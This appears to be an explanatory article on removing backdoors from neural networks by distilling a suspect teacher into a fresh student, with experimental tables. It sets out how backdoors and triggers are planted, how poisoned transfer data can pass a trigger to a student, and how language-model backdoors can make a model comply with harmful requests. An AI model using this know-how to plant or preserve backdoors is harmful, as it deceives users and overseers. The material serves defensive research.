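# Distilling a backdoored model into a fresh student on clean, unlabeled or synthetic data

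## Backdoors, distillation, and why a student might not inherit the trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker builds into a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output the attacker chose. Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to turn a large model into a smaller one that takes less compute to run.

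Because a backdoored model behaves normally when its trigger is absent, researchers have proposed using distillation to remove the backdoor. The user runs trigger-free inputs through the suspect model, trains a new model to match its outputs, and discards the original. Yoshida and Fujino (2020) proposed an early version of this method for image classifiers in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, and reported that the distilled model performed as well as a model without a backdoor. Later researchers found settings in which the method works and others in which the student responds to the trigger almost as reliably as its teacher.

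### How a backdoor gets into a model

The simplest way to backdoor an image classifier is to tamper with its training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this with MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They copied a random share of the training images, added the pixel to the copies, and gave each copy the label the attacker wanted, such as "5" for an image of a 1. Then they trained an ordinary network on the originals and the copies. Its error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on the originals. On digits with the pixel, it failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The attack still worked when the altered copies made up only 10% of the training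 set.

The same method worked on road signs. Gu and colleagues trained a detector that sorts American signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for one without the backdoor, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

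Training on both kinds of image amounts to minimizing a loss with two parts, which Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(T(x),\,y)\;+\;L(T(x+\delta),\,t)\,\big]$$

Here $T$ is the model that will later serve as teacher, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the trigger, and $t$ is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to predict. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model puts high probability on the given label. The first term is for the clean task and the second is for the trigger task. A network can do well on both, and it may use largely separate parts for each. In the road-sign detectors, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present, while the trigger left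 the other neurons' activity unchanged.

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's output. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) used a patch trigger to poison 10% of the training data in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Across 14 models, clean accuracy averaged 92.76% and ASR averaged 99.93%. A buyer who checks only clean accuracy would accept such a model, because an ordinary validation set contains no triggers.

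An ASR needs a baseline, because a model without a backdoor will also misclassify some triggered inputs as the target class. For language models, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) reports the false trigger rate alongside the ASR. The attacker's target in these models may be a kind of behavior, such as complying with harmful requests, and the false trigger rate is the share of responses that show this behavior when the trigger is absent.

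### What a student copies from its teacher

A classifier computes one raw score, a logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, added a temperature $\tau$ to that function for distillation:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly, which is useful because the small probabilities hold information. In their example, a model may give an image of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. The full set of teacher probabilities for an input is its soft label, while the hard label is only the top answer.

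The student trains on the transfer data, the inputs on which it must match the teacher. For each one, the usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's probabilities $q$, both at the same temperature:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The distillation loss is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. It doesn't use the correct label, so the transfer data can be unlabeled. Someone who has labels can add an ordinary cross-entropy term. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

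This worked example uses the road signs, with invented logits for the classes stop, speed limit and warning, in that order. The distillation temperature is 3.

| | Logits | Probabilities at τ = 1 | Probabilities at τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, plain stop sign | 6, 3, 1 | 0.946, 0.047, 0.006 | 0.642, 0.236, 0.121 |
| Half-trained student, same image | 3, 3, 0 | 0.488, 0.488, 0.024 | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 |
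| Teacher, stop sign with yellow sticker | 2, 9, 1 | 0.001, 0.999, 0.000 | 0.083, 0.857, 0.060 |

For the plain stop sign, the teacher's hard label is "stop". Its soft label at temperature 3 also gives "speed limit" about twice the probability of "warning". The half-trained student cannot yet tell stop from speed limit, and its KL divergence from the teacher on this image is 0.102. Hinton and colleagues derived the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits as $(q_k - p_k)/\tau$. Here the gradients are −0.073 for stop, +0.062 for speed limit and +0.011 for warning. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the stop logit rises and the other two fall. This continues until the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

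In a language model, the classes are tokens, the word fragments from which the model builds its text, and the model produces a set of probabilities over them at every position. In logit distillation, the student learns to match those probabilities. The student can also train on text the teacher wrote, which is called sequence distillation, but then it learns only from the tokens the teacher sampled.

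### What the defender has to work with

Suppose an attacker trains a teacher with a backdoor and uploads it to a public repository such as Hugging Face. A user downloads it, perhaps to distill it for a phone or another small device. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) assume that the attacker controls the teacher's training completely but knows neither the student's architecture nor the details of the distillation. De Muri and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker. They argue that people tend to distill language models on a few well-known public datasets, so an attacker can guess which inputs the user will choose.

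Hong and colleagues assume that the defender cannot access the teacher's original training data. Pang and colleagues also give the defender some clean, unlabeled images, 2,500 in their main comparison. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class, or even whether the teacher has a backdoor. A few labeled examples are enough to measure clean accuracy, but measuring the ASR directly requires the trigger. The defender aims to lower the ASR while losing as little clean accuracy as possible.

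Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, describe a milder case. The defender trains the teacher on a large dataset of uncertain origin, which may contain poisoned images, and then distills it on a smaller, trusted dataset. The attacker can tamper with the large dataset but not with the training.

Two simpler remedies have drawbacks. Training a new model on the trusted inputs alone wastes whatever the suspect model learned from a much larger dataset, and it is impossible without labels. Retraining part of the suspect model on clean data is another option, but the backdoor can survive it. Gu and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of their backdoored American traffic-sign network and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network reached 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network built the same way from a backdoor-free American one scored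 72.7% and 70.2%. Distillation transfers much of what the suspect model learned to a new network without reusing the old weights.

### Why the trigger should leave no signal

The loss that the student minimizes is an average over the $n$ transfer inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(T(x_i)\,\|\,S(x_i)\big)$$

A student $S$ might match the teacher perfectly on the plain stop sign and give the same output when the yellow sticker is added. Using the table's numbers, its KL divergence from the teacher on the stickered sign would be 0.89, almost nine times the half-trained student's error on the plain one. If the stickered sign were in the transfer data, training would push the student hard toward "speed limit". If it is not, the 0.89 is not part of the loss and produces no gradient, so the student can reach zero loss without learning what the sticker does.

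Suppose a model $T'$, trained without a backdoor, gives the same outputs as the backdoored teacher $T$ on every transfer input. If we train one student from each teacher, with the same starting weights and the same inputs in the same order, every loss value and gradient step is the same, so the two students end up identical. The student of $T$ therefore responds to the trigger exactly as the student of $T'$ does. In practice, two separately trained teachers never agree exactly, so the argument needs the weaker premise that any differences between their outputs on the transfer data are unrelated to the trigger.

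Yoshida and Fujino made this argument briefly in 2020, writing that clean data does not activate the backdoor. De Muri and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why earlier language-model backdoors failed to pass to students. Attackers choose rare words as triggers to avoid discovery, and those words hardly occur in the instructions people distill on, so distillation provides no signal about the backdoor. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) contrast knowledge that shifts a teacher's outputs at many positions with a backdoor, which they say changes the outputs only under the trigger.

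The comparison of the two students holds only under four conditions, and a practitioner who relies on distillation has to make sure all four are met.

1. No transfer input activates the teacher's trigger response. One stickered stop sign among a hundred transfer images would add about 0.009 to the average loss in the example above, and the student could remove that amount only by learning the sticker. Since the defender does not know the trigger, the practical safeguard is to know where the inputs came from. Even that can fall short if the trigger is something ordinary: Liu and colleagues use the variance of an image's pixel values, which every collection of photographs contains in high and low degrees. Inputs that an algorithm generates with the teacher's help can also break this condition. Tampering with the transfer data is a danger even when the teacher is honest, as Ma (2025), in *How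 to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, showed by adding triggered images, altered so that a clean teacher already gave them the attacker's label.

2. The teacher's outputs on those inputs carry no trace of the trigger rule. Suppose some stop signs stand in front of yellow leaves, and the backdoored teacher gives them a speed-limit logit of 4 where an honest one would give 3. The hard label is still "stop", but the speed-limit share of the soft label rises from 0.24 to 0.30, and a student could pick up a link between yellow and speed limits from many such images. Soft labels can teach a good deal about inputs that the student never sees. Hinton and colleagues distilled an MNIST classifier after removing every 3 from the transfer data. Once they had corrected the student's bias against the missing class, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Ordinary backdoors may leave much less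 behind. Wang and Zhao suppose that, when an attacker trains the clean task and the trigger task together at a high learning rate, the two become decoupled, and the outputs on clean inputs carry almost no backdoor signal. That is a conjecture about common attacks, and an attacker who plans for distillation can set out to break this condition. The defender, who has no honest copy of the teacher for comparison, has little means of checking it directly.

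3. The student does not start with the backdoor. Hong and colleagues state this as an assumption: before training, the student's output on an input with the trigger is the same as its output without it, $S(x+\delta) = S(x)$. The loss contains no term for triggered inputs, so it gives the student no reason to learn the trigger rule and equally no reason to drop one that it already has. Any weights copied from the teacher may bring the rule along. A fresh student, whose starting weights are random or come from a separate trusted model, avoids this. The choice is entirely the defender's, though it can cost accuracy when transfer data is scarce, which is why some defenses keep part of the teacher's weights.

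4. The student does not come to respond to the trigger by itself. Some patterns push almost any classifier toward a wrong answer, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Researchers call a single pattern that does this across most inputs a universal adversarial perturbation. Wang and Zhao therefore require of a genuine trigger that a benign model should not respond strongly to it, and they argue that the triggers in several earlier attacks on distillation fail this test. With such a trigger, even the student of an honest teacher would give the attacker's output, and no amount of care over the transfer data or the starting weights would prevent it. To tell this case from an inherited backdoor, an evaluator who knows the trigger has to try it on a model that never learned from the suspect teacher.

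## Distilling on clean data like the teacher's own

Distillation is easiest to do safely when the defender can get trigger-free inputs like the teacher's training data, such as photographs of American road signs for a model that classifies them. The student then trains on the kind of input it will receive in use.

### The procedure

The basic version has five steps.

1. Collect the inputs. They need no labels, but they should come from somewhere the attacker could not reach. The teacher's own training set is an obvious source and an unsafe one, because the attacker may have planted triggers there. Set some of the inputs aside for checking progress.

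2. Record the teacher's soft labels. Run each input through the teacher and store the probabilities at a raised temperature; Ma uses 5. If the training code crops or flips images, run the teacher on each altered copy too, so that its answer belongs to exactly the pixels the student receives.

3. Train a student from random weights to minimize the KL divergence from those soft labels.

4. Stop when the divergence on the inputs set aside no longer falls. This check needs no labels. Hong and colleagues trained until the student converged, which took 170 epochs (passes through the data) on 10,000 images.

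5. Measure the clean accuracy of teacher and student on a small labeled test set. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves also measure the ASR.

With the optional cross-entropy term for labeled transfer data, the loss for one input is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L(S(x),\,y)\;+\;\lambda\,\tau^2\,D_{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x))$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the teacher gets. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the unlabeled procedure, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is ordinary training without a teacher. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the temperature, which shrinks the gradients of the KL term. For the half-trained student in the road-sign example, the KL gradient on the stop logit was −0.073 at a temperature of 3, while the cross-entropy gradient from the correct label is 0.488 − 1 = −0.512. Multiplying −0.073 by 9 gives −0.66, so the teacher and the label now pull about equally hard.

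### Two steps from 2020

Yoshida and Fujino published this procedure in several forms in 2020. Their journal article covers only the distillation. *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* adds a second step that finds the tampered training images. They presented both steps at AISec, a workshop on AI and security, in *Disabling Backdoor and Identifying Poison Data by using Knowledge Distillation*.

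In their setting, an attacker adds tampered images to a training dataset, and the user has both the dataset and the backdoored model trained on it. The user distills the model on separate, clean, unlabeled images, then runs the original training images through both models. If, for example, the backdoored model classifies a stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign and the distilled model still classifies it as a stop sign, the disagreement marks the image as tampered. The user may also learn the trigger by looking through the marked images. Someone who only downloaded a teacher has no comparable way to find it.

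The comparison can miss clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Both models will usually give such an image the same, correct label, so the image passes.

A later survey, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), describes the aim of distilling a suspect model as "knowledge filtering", or passing on only what the clean task needs. One of the two distillation defenses it covers uses the suspect model itself as the student and a fine-tuned version of it as the teacher. The other reinitializes weights, which its developers say damages the model's performance on both the clean task and the trigger task.

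### Ten attacks and 10,000 clean images

Hong and colleagues tested whether ten backdoors would pass from a teacher to a fresh student. For each backdoor, they trained a teacher, a small WideResNet-16-2, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training set poisoned. They then distilled it into a network about a third its size, using 10,000 clean, unlabeled images, a fifth of the dataset's training images. Average ASR fell from 98.7% in the teachers to 5.5% in the students, but average clean accuracy also fell, from 92.8% to 75.5%.

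| Trigger | Teacher accuracy (%) | Teacher ASR (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Student ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid in the corner | 92.1 | 99.9 | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| BadNets, square in the corner | 93.4 | 97.8 | 76.2 | 9.1 |
| Trojan, 3×3 square | 93.4 | 98.7 | 72.9 | 1.7 |
| Trojan, 8×8 square | 93.7 | 99.6 | 72.6 | 17.8 |
| Trojan, watermark | 93.8 | 100 | 77.5 | 11.1 |
| Blend, faint pattern over the image | 93.9 | 99.7 | 78.0 | 4.3 |
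| Clean-label | 91.2 | 94.3 | 69.4 | 2.1 |
| Sig, signal spread over the image | 90.5 | 97.3 | 77.4 | 0.0 |
| Invisible (ℓ2) | 93.9 | 100 | 77.2 | 1.2 |
| Invisible (ℓ0) | 92.4 | 99.6 | 79.2 | 3.7 |

Seven of the ten students had an ASR of 4.3% or less, which is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. A student with 75.5% accuracy gets about a quarter of clean images wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 2.7% of the images that don't belong to it.

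The other three, at 9.1%, 11.1% and 17.8%, are harder to interpret. The teacher's soft labels may have carried a trace of the trigger rule. Or the trigger may push any weak student toward the target class, even without a backdoor, since an 8×8 square covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image. Hong and colleagues don't report how a student of a clean teacher responds to the same triggers, a control that would settle the question. Ma ran such controls on other images, with a white square in the corner as the trigger. When the teacher and transfer data were both clean, small transformer students classified between 19% and 39% of Chihuahuas with the square as Egyptian cats. So a student can reach 17.8% without inheriting a backdoor, though that doesn't prove this one did.

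The accuracy gap also limits the second step that Yoshida and Fujino proposed, which flags training images on which the teacher and student disagree. The teacher with the BadNets grid scores 92.1% on clean test images and its student scores 74.6%, so they must disagree on at least 17.5% of those images. If the same held on a training set of 45,000 clean and 5,000 tampered images, the comparison would flag at least about 7,900 clean images along with nearly all the tampered ones. The user should still be able to identify the target class, because the teacher gives almost every tampered image the same label, while the false alarms should be scattered over ten classes.

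### Conventional triggers on ImageNet

ImageNet is a much larger test, with over 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it to compare their own attack, designed to survive distillation, with four conventional ones: BadNets; Blend, which overlays a semi-transparent pattern; Refool, which adds what looks like a reflection; and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. They distilled a ResNet50 teacher into a ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family, for 100 epochs on clean images.

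| Attack | Teacher accuracy (%) | Teacher ASR (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Student ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.74 | – | 70.50 | – |
| BadNets | 76.46 | 99.11 | 70.97 | 0.11 |
| Refool | 75.65 | 97.73 | 70.45 | 0.80 |
| WaNet | 76.19 | 99.98 | 70.75 | 0.09 |
| Blend | 75.98 | 99.89 | 70.37 | 0.10 |

A classifier that guessed at random would choose the target class 0.1% of the time, and three of the four students are at about that level. The Refool student's rate is eight times higher but still below 1%. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 teacher and a ResNet18 with half the channels as the student, and the student ASRs ranged from 0.12% to 0.98%. In both experiments, every student of a backdoored teacher came within half a percentage point of the clean accuracy of a student whose teacher had no backdoor, so removing these four backdoors did not noticeably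 reduce accuracy. The drop from about 76% to about 70% came from using a smaller network, since the student of the clean teacher had the same drop.

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that images with a conventional trigger lie outside the support of clean data, meaning the set of inputs that occur in it with non-negligible frequency. They also looked for the backdoor in the teacher's convolutional channels, each of which responds to some feature of the image. For each attack, they picked the four channels that contributed most to the target class on triggered images, then ranked them against ordinary channels by their contribution on 20,000 random clean images. The BadNets and Blend channels ranked at about the 20th percentile, Refool's at the 10th and WaNet's below the 1st. The backdoor channels are thus mostly inactive on clean images, much like the trigger neurons that Gu and colleagues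 found in their road-sign detectors.

Lee and colleagues did use labels, however. They gave the teacher's soft labels a weight of 0.7 in the loss and made up the rest with cross-entropy on the true labels. For a conventional trigger this probably matters little, because neither part of the loss is computed on triggered images. It could matter if the backdoor affected the teacher's outputs on clean images, because the attacker doesn't control the true labels. One version of Lee and colleagues' attack did become much weaker in the student when they lowered the teacher's weight from 0.7 to 0.5. A defender with no labels can't add the cross-entropy term, so the experiment by Hong and colleagues is more relevant to that case.

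### What the accuracy cost depends on

Hong and colleagues' student models lost 17 points of accuracy on average, while Lee and colleagues' lost no more than they would have with a clean teacher. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the networks, the number of classes and the use of labels. The amount of data is the most likely cause of the difference, because ImageNet has over 120 times as many images as the 10,000 that Hong and colleagues used.

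Other results in the paper support this. The same student architecture reached 89.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when distilled on synthetic images, so it was large enough for the task, though that student also inherited the backdoor, with an ASR of 99.0%. A better teacher did not help, since the student distilled on clean images reached only 72.0% with a teacher three times the size and 94.5% accurate. Hong and colleagues did not vary the number of clean images while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence that the amount of data matters remains indirect.

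Some tasks need less data. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, Hong and colleagues distilled a teacher with 88.1% clean accuracy into a student with 89.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 0.3%. GTSRB photographs show the signs from almost the same angle, so a modest sample may cover most of what the classifier will meet. A defender can't assume that the accuracy loss on one dataset will be the same on another, and has to measure it.

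With labels and enough data, the suspect teacher may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on ImageNet labels alone, and it reached 69.76% accuracy. The same architecture reached between 70.37% and 70.97% as the student of a backdoored ResNet50. Even if the students' slightly longer training (100 epochs against 90) made no difference, the teacher added about one point. A defender with those labeled images could give up that point and avoid training the new model on the backdoored teacher's outputs.

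Hong and colleagues don't report what their small network would achieve on 10,000 labeled images without a teacher, so the teacher's contribution to the 75.5% is unknown. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Ma found that students became more accurate as the weight of a clean teacher rose from 0 to 1. On ten ImageNet classes, however, a ResNet student reached 81% with labels and teacher weighted equally and 77% with the teacher alone, and transformer students lost 12 to 15 points when Ma removed the labels.

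A defender with labeled data can check whether distillation improves accuracy by training the student's architecture on that data alone and comparing the result with the distilled student. This takes one extra training run. If the two models are about equally accurate, there is no reason to keep the one that learned from the suspect teacher.

### When the clean pool is not clean

Everything so far assumes that nobody has tampered with the transfer data, which is a strong assumption for images from the web, open repositories or outside suppliers. Ma tested what an attacker can do by tampering only with the transfer data when the teacher is clean.

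The simplest attack is to add a white square to some images of deer and relabel them "frog". On CIFAR-10 this worked almost perfectly when the student trained only on the labels. As Ma gave the teacher's outputs more weight, the attack success rate dropped, and it was nearly zero when the student trained only on those outputs. A teacher without the backdoor still labels a deer with a white square "deer", so each of these images teaches the student to ignore the square.

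Ma therefore changed the images until the teacher itself misclassified them. To make the teacher classify a photograph of a deer as a frog, Ma added a faint perturbation calculated for that purpose. Ma then put a white 3×3 square in the corner and added the image to the transfer data only if the teacher still classified it as a frog. Because the perturbation differs from image to image while the square is always the same, the square is an easy cue for the student to learn. Ma then tested the students on ordinary deer images with the square and no perturbation.

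With the stronger methods for computing the perturbation, students classified 99% to 100% of those deer as frogs, even when they trained on the teacher's outputs alone. Students distilled from the same teacher on clean data did so 3% to 4% of the time. Clean accuracy was 79% to 82%, slightly higher than that of the students trained on clean data. Some methods failed, including CW, which produced an ASR of 13% or less. Ma attributes this to a teacher signal that was less stable or that depended on the perturbation, which is missing at test time. Shrinking the student to about a quarter of its original size left the ASR at 99% or above.

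The attack doesn't need many images. In a separate experiment, Ma increased the share of deer images that were tampered with from 10% to 100%, and the ASR rose from about 75% to above 95%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so 10% of the deer images is 500 images, or 1% of the transfer data. The experiments covered only one pair of classes on CIFAR-10 and assumed an attacker who can compute perturbations against the teacher, which anyone can do if the teacher is free to download.

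Contaminating the student's data is much easier when the teacher is backdoored, because the attacker no longer has to fool the teacher. A plain photograph of a stop sign with a yellow sticker is enough, because the teacher will label it "speed limit". For the student, this amounts to ordinary data poisoning of the kind Gu and colleagues used in 2017, except that the teacher does the mislabeling. This may not even require a second attack. If someone poisoned the teacher by planting images on the web, a defender who scrapes the same sites for unlabeled data could collect the same images. Text that a defender gathers to distill a language model is exposed in the same way.

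None of these experiments shows how many triggered images a pool can contain before the student picks up a backdoored teacher's rule. Hong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues kept triggered images out of the clean pool altogether, and Ma varied their number only with a teacher that had no backdoor. In Ma's experiment, 1% was enough even though the student had to learn the square from images that also carried a perturbation, which is a competing cue. A plain trigger under a backdoored teacher has no competing cue, so an even smaller share might be enough.

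## Choosing the student's starting weights and what it copies

Distillation from random weights works well when data is plentiful, as it was on ImageNet, but Hong and colleagues' student models lost a good deal of accuracy with only 10,000 images. A defender with few images can instead start the student from the teacher's own weights, after damaging them. This student can already do much of the clean task and needs less data to recover the rest, but it may also keep part of the trigger rule.

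The defender therefore has to decide how much to damage the teacher's weights before the student starts from them. A student that starts as an exact copy gives the teacher's outputs on every input, so the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero, and distillation leaves the backdoor intact. A fresh student, which keeps none of the teacher's weights, needs the most data.

### Re-initializing part of the teacher

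Pang and colleagues give the student the teacher's architecture, a ResNet-18, and replace some of the weights in each layer. For every weight in layer $l$, they draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the layer's ratio $\delta_l$, the weight gets a new random value, and otherwise it keeps the teacher's value:

$$W_l^{\text{student}} = (1-m_l)\odot W_l^{\text{teacher}} + m_l\odot W_l^{\text{random}}$$

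Here $m_l$ is a mask that is 1 where a weight gets a new value and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The ratio is 0.01 in the first convolutional layer and the first two of the network's eight blocks, then 0.03, 0.09 and 0.27 in the next three pairs of blocks, and 0.1 in the final layer. Because the deep blocks hold most of the weights, about a fifth of all the student's weights get new values. The student then trains for 100 epochs to minimize the KL divergence from the teacher on unlabeled images.

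The ratios rise with depth because shallow layers detect simple features that the clean task needs. Re-initializing only a shallow layer of a BadNets teacher mixed the features of the ten classes, but the trigger still pointed to the target class. Re-initializing a deep layer kept the classes separate and disrupted part of the backdoor.

Distillation with 2,500 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks from 97.18% to 3.74%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.74% to 91.59%. On GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset, ASR fell from 97.48% to 0.54% and accuracy from 97.91% to 97.05%. Pang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same CIFAR-10 teachers on 2,500 labeled images without re-initializing any weights, which left an average ASR of 21.31%. For the clean-label attack, ASR was 97.14% after fine-tuning and 1.81% after distillation. The two methods differ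 in both starting weights and training signal, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the difference in ASR.

To test the choice of ratios, Pang and colleagues also tried re-initializing the same overall share of weights with one ratio for every layer and with ratios that fall with depth.

| Attack (CIFAR-10) | Teacher ASR (%) | Student ASR, rising ratios (%) | Student ASR, uniform ratio (%) | Student ASR, falling ratios (%) |
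|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.93 | 3.00 | 4.88 | 2.38 |
| Blend | 100.00 | 4.90 | 4.54 | 3.32 |
| Input-aware (trigger varies by image) | 91.35 | 1.96 | 1.72 | 2.68 |
| Clean-label | 99.55 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 1.05 |
| Sig | 95.09 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.07 |
| WaNet | 97.15 | 9.86 | 7.35 | 2.17 |
| **Mean ASR** | 97.18 | 3.74 | 3.87 | 2.11 |
| **Mean clean accuracy** | 92.74 | 91.59 | 91.39 | 86.30 |

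The uniform ratio came within 0.2 points of the rising ratios on both measures, so tuning the ratio by layer seems to add little. The shallow layers still need protection. Falling ratios gave the lowest ASR but lowered accuracy by another five points, because matching the teacher's output probabilities did not restore the lost low-level features.

The method worked less well when the attacker had poisoned more of the teacher's training data. For BadNets, the student's ASR was 3.0% at a 10% poisoning rate and 19.3% at a 20% rate. Pang and colleagues suspect that heavy poisoning biases the teacher toward the target class in general, and that the student picks up this bias. If so, the teacher's outputs on clean images carry a trace of the backdoor. The weights that the student kept could explain the result equally well. Training a fresh student from the same teacher would help separate the two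 explanations, but the researchers don't report doing this.

### Subtracting the attacker's updates

The best controlled comparison between kept and random starting weights comes from federated learning, in which many clients train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current global model, every client trains it on its own data and returns the weight changes, and the server averages them. A malicious client can plant a backdoor in the global model by training on triggered inputs.

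Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, consider a server that identifies the attacker only after the attacker has taken part in many rounds. The server has stored the sum of each client's updates, so it can subtract the attacker's share from the final model:

$$M'_K = M_K - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\Delta M_{t,i}$$

Here $M_K$ is the global model after $K$ rounds, $N$ is the number of clients, and $\Delta M_{t,i}$ is the update from attacker $i$ in round $t$. Subtracting the attacker's updates does not recover the model that the honest clients would have trained alone, because they computed their later updates on top of the attacker's. Those later updates no longer fit the subtracted model, and its accuracy usually collapses. To restore accuracy, the server distills the old, backdoored global model into the subtracted one, using about as much unlabeled,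 trigger-free data as one client holds.

Wu and colleagues simulated ten clients, including one attacker. They also distilled the same teacher into a student with random weights. Subtraction alone cut the attack success rate to 0% on the image tasks in the table and to 5.6% on the film reviews.

| Task and network | Accuracy, backdoored model | Accuracy, after subtraction | Accuracy, subtracted then distilled | Accuracy, random student | ASR, backdoored model | ASR, subtracted then distilled | ASR, random student |
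|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 84.1 | 32.9 | 84.8 | 78.6 | 96.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 78.3 | 26.6 | 79.1 | 72.8 | 94.7 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 78.8 | 37.3 | 79.4 | 68.4 | 86.9 | 4.4 | 14.7 |
| GTSRB, AlexNet | 99.7 | 11.2 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| IMDB film reviews, DistilBERT | 92.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 88.1 | 100 | 7.5 | 12.3 |

The students that kept the subtracted weights were more accurate in every row, by up to 11 points. The random students also had a higher ASR in four of the five rows. Ordinary mistakes probably account for much of their higher ASR. The IMDB task has only two classes, and its random student misclassifies 11.9% of clean reviews and 12.3% of triggered ones. On CIFAR-10, one of the attackers' goals was to have trucks classified as cars, which weak models confuse anyway. The traffic-sign student doesn't fit this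 explanation, because it misclassifies only 1.7% of clean signs but has an ASR of 7.5%.

Unlike most defenders, the server knows which changes to undo. Someone who downloads a finished teacher has no record of the attacker's updates and can only re-initialize weights blindly, as Pang and colleagues do.

Backdoors left in the starting weights can also survive distillation. In one MNIST experiment, four attackers each planted one part of a trigger, all with the same target class. When the server subtracted only one attacker's updates before distilling, the complete trigger still worked. The server had to subtract at least two attackers' updates to remove the backdoor. In another experiment, the four attackers used different triggers and targets. Subtracting one attacker's updates left the other three backdoors as strong as before, but distillation then cut their success to a low level. Wu and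 colleagues don't explain why distilling on clean data worked in the second experiment but not in the first.

They also measured how much contamination the transfer data can contain when the teacher has a backdoor, by mixing in triggered MNIST images and distilling with ten random seeds. The student was clean when triggered images made up less than 10% of the data. Ma's attack on CIFAR-10 needed only 1%, though that attacker had altered the images to mislead a clean teacher. The MNIST student may have been unusually hard to contaminate, because it still classified 93.6% of digits correctly after the subtraction and had little left to learn. A fresh student has to learn everything from the transfer data, so 10% is not a safe limit for it.

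### Abilities that the outputs do not show

A student that keeps some of the teacher's weights may retain more than its outputs show. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this in language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Unlearning aims to remove an ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, from a trained model. Existing methods mostly suppress the ability, and a few steps of fine-tuning on relevant text restore it.

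In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle model on the English text alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students' outputs ended up almost the same as the oracle's, with a KL divergence close to zero. But when the researchers fine-tuned the students on Korean text, the one that started from the bilingual weights learned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened when the ability to be removed was multiplication and division.

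Developers who want to remove an ability have no oracle, so the researchers repeated the test on models treated with three existing unlearning methods. Distilling these models into randomly initialized students made the abilities much slower to return, and in some cases the students relearned them almost as slowly as a model never trained on the unwanted data.

Training a language model from random weights is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried adding noise to the weights, a method they call UNDO. The student's starting weights are

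$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

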